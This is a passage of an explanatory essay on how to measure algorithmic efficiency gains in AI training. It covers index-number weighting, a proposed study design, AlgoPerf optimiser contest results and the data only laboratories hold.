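Statisticians face the same choice when they measure inflation. They can calculate what last year's purchases would cost at this year's prices, or what this year's purchases would have cost at last year's prices. The results differ because people buy more of whatever has become cheaper.

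In the example, keeping the old mix of tasks gives the 4.8-fold gain. Suppose instead that users keep spending one unit on each task, so they do 50 times as much of the first, 10 times as much of the second and twice as much of the third. This new workload would have taken 62 units with the old methods and takes 3 with the new ones, a gain of about 21-fold. One common price index takes the geometric mean of the two gains, which here is 10.

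Which figure is right therefore depends on how easily people can replace slow-improving tasks with fast-improving ones. Tadepalli's model represents this with the elasticity of substitution, which he sets at 0.61, between 0, where people must do the tasks in fixed proportions, and 1, where the share they spend on each stays constant. At that value, the overall gain in the example would be about 7. The issue doesn't arise in his model because he assumes that efficiency is the same on every task AI can do. If efficiency rises much more slowly on some research tasks than on others, the slow ones will limit the overall gain, and an ordinary average will make self-sustaining progress look more likely than it is.

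A study also can't include tasks that were previously impossible in an average, though it can report them separately. If no practical amount of compute would let a 2019 method solve competition mathematics problems, the efficiency gain on those problems has no definite size. Price indexes have a similar problem with new products.

### A study that could show a general rate

Researchers would need to publish their list of tasks, with weights, before measuring anything. They could draw the tasks at random from a broad catalogue of the work people do, as Sherry and Thompson drew algorithm problems from textbooks. The list would then include neglected tasks as well as popular benchmarks, which would remove the selection bias that Grace described.

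The number of tasks matters too. If 30 randomly chosen tasks all improved faster than Moore's law, one could be 95% confident that at least 90% of the tasks in the catalogue had done so. With nine tasks, that minimum share would fall to about 72%.

Researchers would need to train each recipe at several compute budgets and compare the recipes at several levels of performance. Otherwise, they could mistake the gain at one scale or performance level for the gain at all of them. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best new optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs instead grew with scale, so no simple correction for scale would suit every method.

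The researchers should also include a training recipe from every year or two, because the choice of baseline can make methods appear to have improved when they have not changed. They could then compare each recipe with the previous one to see whether new ideas were still producing gains.

Old and new recipes would need the same amount of tuning, so that a poorly tuned baseline doesn't inflate the gain. The comparison should also use only finished runs. Wen and colleagues found that two optimisers can swap rank late in training as the learning rate falls, so a comparison halfway through can favour the one that finishes worse.

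To separate the effects of algorithms from those of data, researchers would first train every recipe on the same text and then repeat the runs with text from different years, as Patel and Han did at small scale. They would need to do the same for post-training. Epoch AI also wants larger experiments that measure the gains from data and post-training.

The study would have to count all the compute behind each model, including the compute used to train any teacher model and generate synthetic text. This would remove the false savings that appear when a small model learns from a large one. A regulator worried about developers who imitate existing models would also need the total without the teacher's compute.

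The final tests should use tasks that no developer could have trained for, such as new ones that the researchers write after the training data is complete and keep private. Gains that come from practising for a well-known benchmark would then mostly disappear. Comparing the results with those from public tests of the same skills would show how large those gains were.

If a study like this found that nearly every task improved but at very different rates, it would establish that progress is broad, but not that it has a single rate. To claim a general rate, the researchers would also have to show that the rate predicts gains on tasks they had left out of the calculation.

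The cost would be manageable at moderate scale, since a language model can be trained once and evaluated on many tests. Testing two recipes on two datasets, with five tuning trials for each combination, would take 20 runs. At 10^21 FLOPs per run, all 20 would cost about $48,000 in rented chips. At 10^23 they would cost about $4.8 million, and at 10^25, still below the largest training runs, about $480 million. The total would be higher because the old recipe needs more compute to reach the same performance.

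### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, a contest between training algorithms, is the closest thing to such a study for a single ingredient of training. It was created by a working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), Dahl, Schneider and colleagues argued that progress on these algorithms had stalled because researchers had no convincing standard way to compare them.

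Entrants may change how training adjusts a network's parameters, how it selects examples and how many it processes at once, but not the network or the dataset. The first contest had eight tasks, which the organisers call workloads: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying images (with two different networks), recognising speech (also with two), predicting the properties of molecules, and translation. Each had a target score and a time limit. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the organisers ran every entry themselves on identical machines with eight V100 chips.

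The contest has two tracks. In one, an entrant may supply a range of settings and the organisers try five of them on each task. In the other, the algorithm gets no outside tuning, so any time it spends adjusting itself counts towards its result.

The scoring rewards reliability. For each task, the organisers compare an entry's time with the fastest entry's time. They then calculate the share of tasks on which the entry came within a factor of 1.5 of the fastest, within a factor of 2, and so on, and combine these shares into one score. An algorithm gets no credit for a task it fails, however fast it is on others. This avoids averaging a finite gain with an infinite one.

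Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the results of the first contest, which attracted 18 entries. The winner of the track with outside tuning, Distributed Shampoo, took about 28% less time than a well-tuned baseline on average. Its gains varied a great deal:

| Task | Baseline's time (share of limit) | Winner's time (share of limit) | Speed-up |
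|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular properties | 0.42 | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| Images (ViT) | 0.91 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Advertisement clicks | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Speech (Conformer) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Speech (DeepSpeech) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| Images (ResNet-50) | Missed target | Missed target | Unknown |

The winner was faster on all seven tasks with a result, so the improvement was broad, but its size varied. Training time fell by more than half on two tasks and barely changed on two others. The winner was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest. The average of 28% matches the geometric mean of the times if ResNet-50 counts as no change. The arithmetic mean would be 25%.

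To check whether entrants had fitted their algorithms too closely to the eight tasks, the organisers also ran the algorithms on altered versions of the tasks that entrants had not seen, for example with a different activation function. Ignoring these tests would have changed the ranking of only two entries. That is encouraging, but a slightly altered network is a much easier test than an unfamiliar task. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended using one or two new tasks instead, because the altered versions were not worth the resources they used.

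In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report new results for the track without outside tuning. They used newer chips, added a language-modelling task and tested 13 entries. The winner, a version of Schedule-Free AdamW, reached the target on six of the nine tasks. No entry reached the target for ResNet-50.

The second-place entry used AdEMAMix, a newer method that adds a long-term memory of earlier training steps to AdamW. But its settings phased in the memory over 500,000 steps, far longer than any of the training runs, so the memory was barely active and the entry was in effect ordinary AdamW. When the researchers entered a version in which the memory worked, it came twelfth. Yet that version was among the fastest on language modelling, where it needed 27% of the time limit, compared with 38% for the AdamW-like version. If the researchers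 had tested only language models, AdEMAMix would have looked like a clear advance.

The winner's advantage over that well-tuned AdamW was also uneven. The winner was 1.7 times as fast on translation, 1.4 times on MRI scans and 1.05 times on advertisement clicks. The two tied on molecular properties, and the winner was slower on one speech task. Each also missed a target that the other reached, AdamW on the other speech task and the winner on language modelling.

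Tuning could change which method scored higher. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of several algorithms and scored them by average speed, partly using projected times for unfinished runs. Muon, a recent optimiser, scored about 30% higher than NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, when each used its best settings for each task. Muon scored about 6% lower when each used one combination of settings for all nine tasks, so whether it counts as progress depends on how much tuning its users can do.

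The ranking also depended on the targets. When the researchers made every target 10% easier, the working version of AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second, and the AdamW-like version fell from second to seventh. However, the change eased some targets much more than others. An older baseline reached the new target for advertisement clicks in about 5% of its original time, but still needed about 75% for language modelling.

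AlgoPerf also shows that a difference in software can be mistaken for a difference between algorithms. The winning method was written for two programming frameworks, PyTorch and JAX. The PyTorch version reached six targets, while the JAX version reached five and came fifth. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in speed between the frameworks.

The gains in AlgoPerf are much smaller than the several-fold annual gains that studies of whole models report. The first contest's baseline rests on ideas from 2016 and 2019, and the winner was on average only about 1.4 times as fast as the baseline. This is compatible with the higher estimates because AlgoPerf holds the network and the data fixed, which excludes most other sources of progress. AlgoPerf also compares current algorithms with one another, so it gives no annual rate. If someone entered well-tuned recipes from 2015,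 2018 and 2021, it could provide an annual rate for training algorithms.

### What existing studies lack and laboratories know

Every condition except the inclusion of neglected tasks has a partial precedent, but no study meets them all. The table compares some of the main studies.

| Study | Tasks | Scale | Tuning | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Mainly image classification | Small | Little | Fixed for images |
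| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting two bodies of text | Very wide range | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Predicting web text | Up to 10^18 FLOPs, then extrapolated | Old and new, but LSTMs uncertain | Fixed |
| Patel and Han | Ten multiple-choice tests | 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs | Limited | Fixed, then varied |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks | Wide range | Not controlled | Not controlled |
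| AlgoPerf | Nine varied tasks | One size per task | Same rules for all | Fixed |

The studies with good controls use small models and few tasks, while those that cover large models rely on whatever models developers released. None of these studies sampled neglected tasks. Busbridge and colleagues show how to count a teacher model's compute, but most estimates of progress either leave it out or try to exclude distilled models. The comparison of publicised and unpublicised benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closest to testing models on tasks nobody trained for, but developers could have trained them on similar tasks.

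Outside researchers could fill many of these gaps with small and medium-sized models. For the largest models, they need information that only the laboratories have, most importantly how much compute went into particular models, including post-training, synthetic data and teacher models. Epoch AI notes that there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend, so existing estimates don't fully capture progress in that stage. OpenAI and Anthropic have published losses, but not the exact training compute behind them.

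Answering Tadepalli's question requires the number of operations a model needs to complete a research task, which outsiders currently infer from prices. Laboratories could publish the ratio of the operations used by an older and a newer model at equal performance without revealing either total. They would have an incentive to choose flattering examples, so outsiders should choose the tasks and the thresholds. OpenAI has let Microsoft test a model on its private code, which suggests companies can share a test without making it public.

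Anthropic also has something close to the weights that an index of AI research would need. According to Tadepalli, its staff have sorted its model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI has automated it. The company has published only aggregate shares, so outsiders cannot yet use the categories to measure progress task by task.
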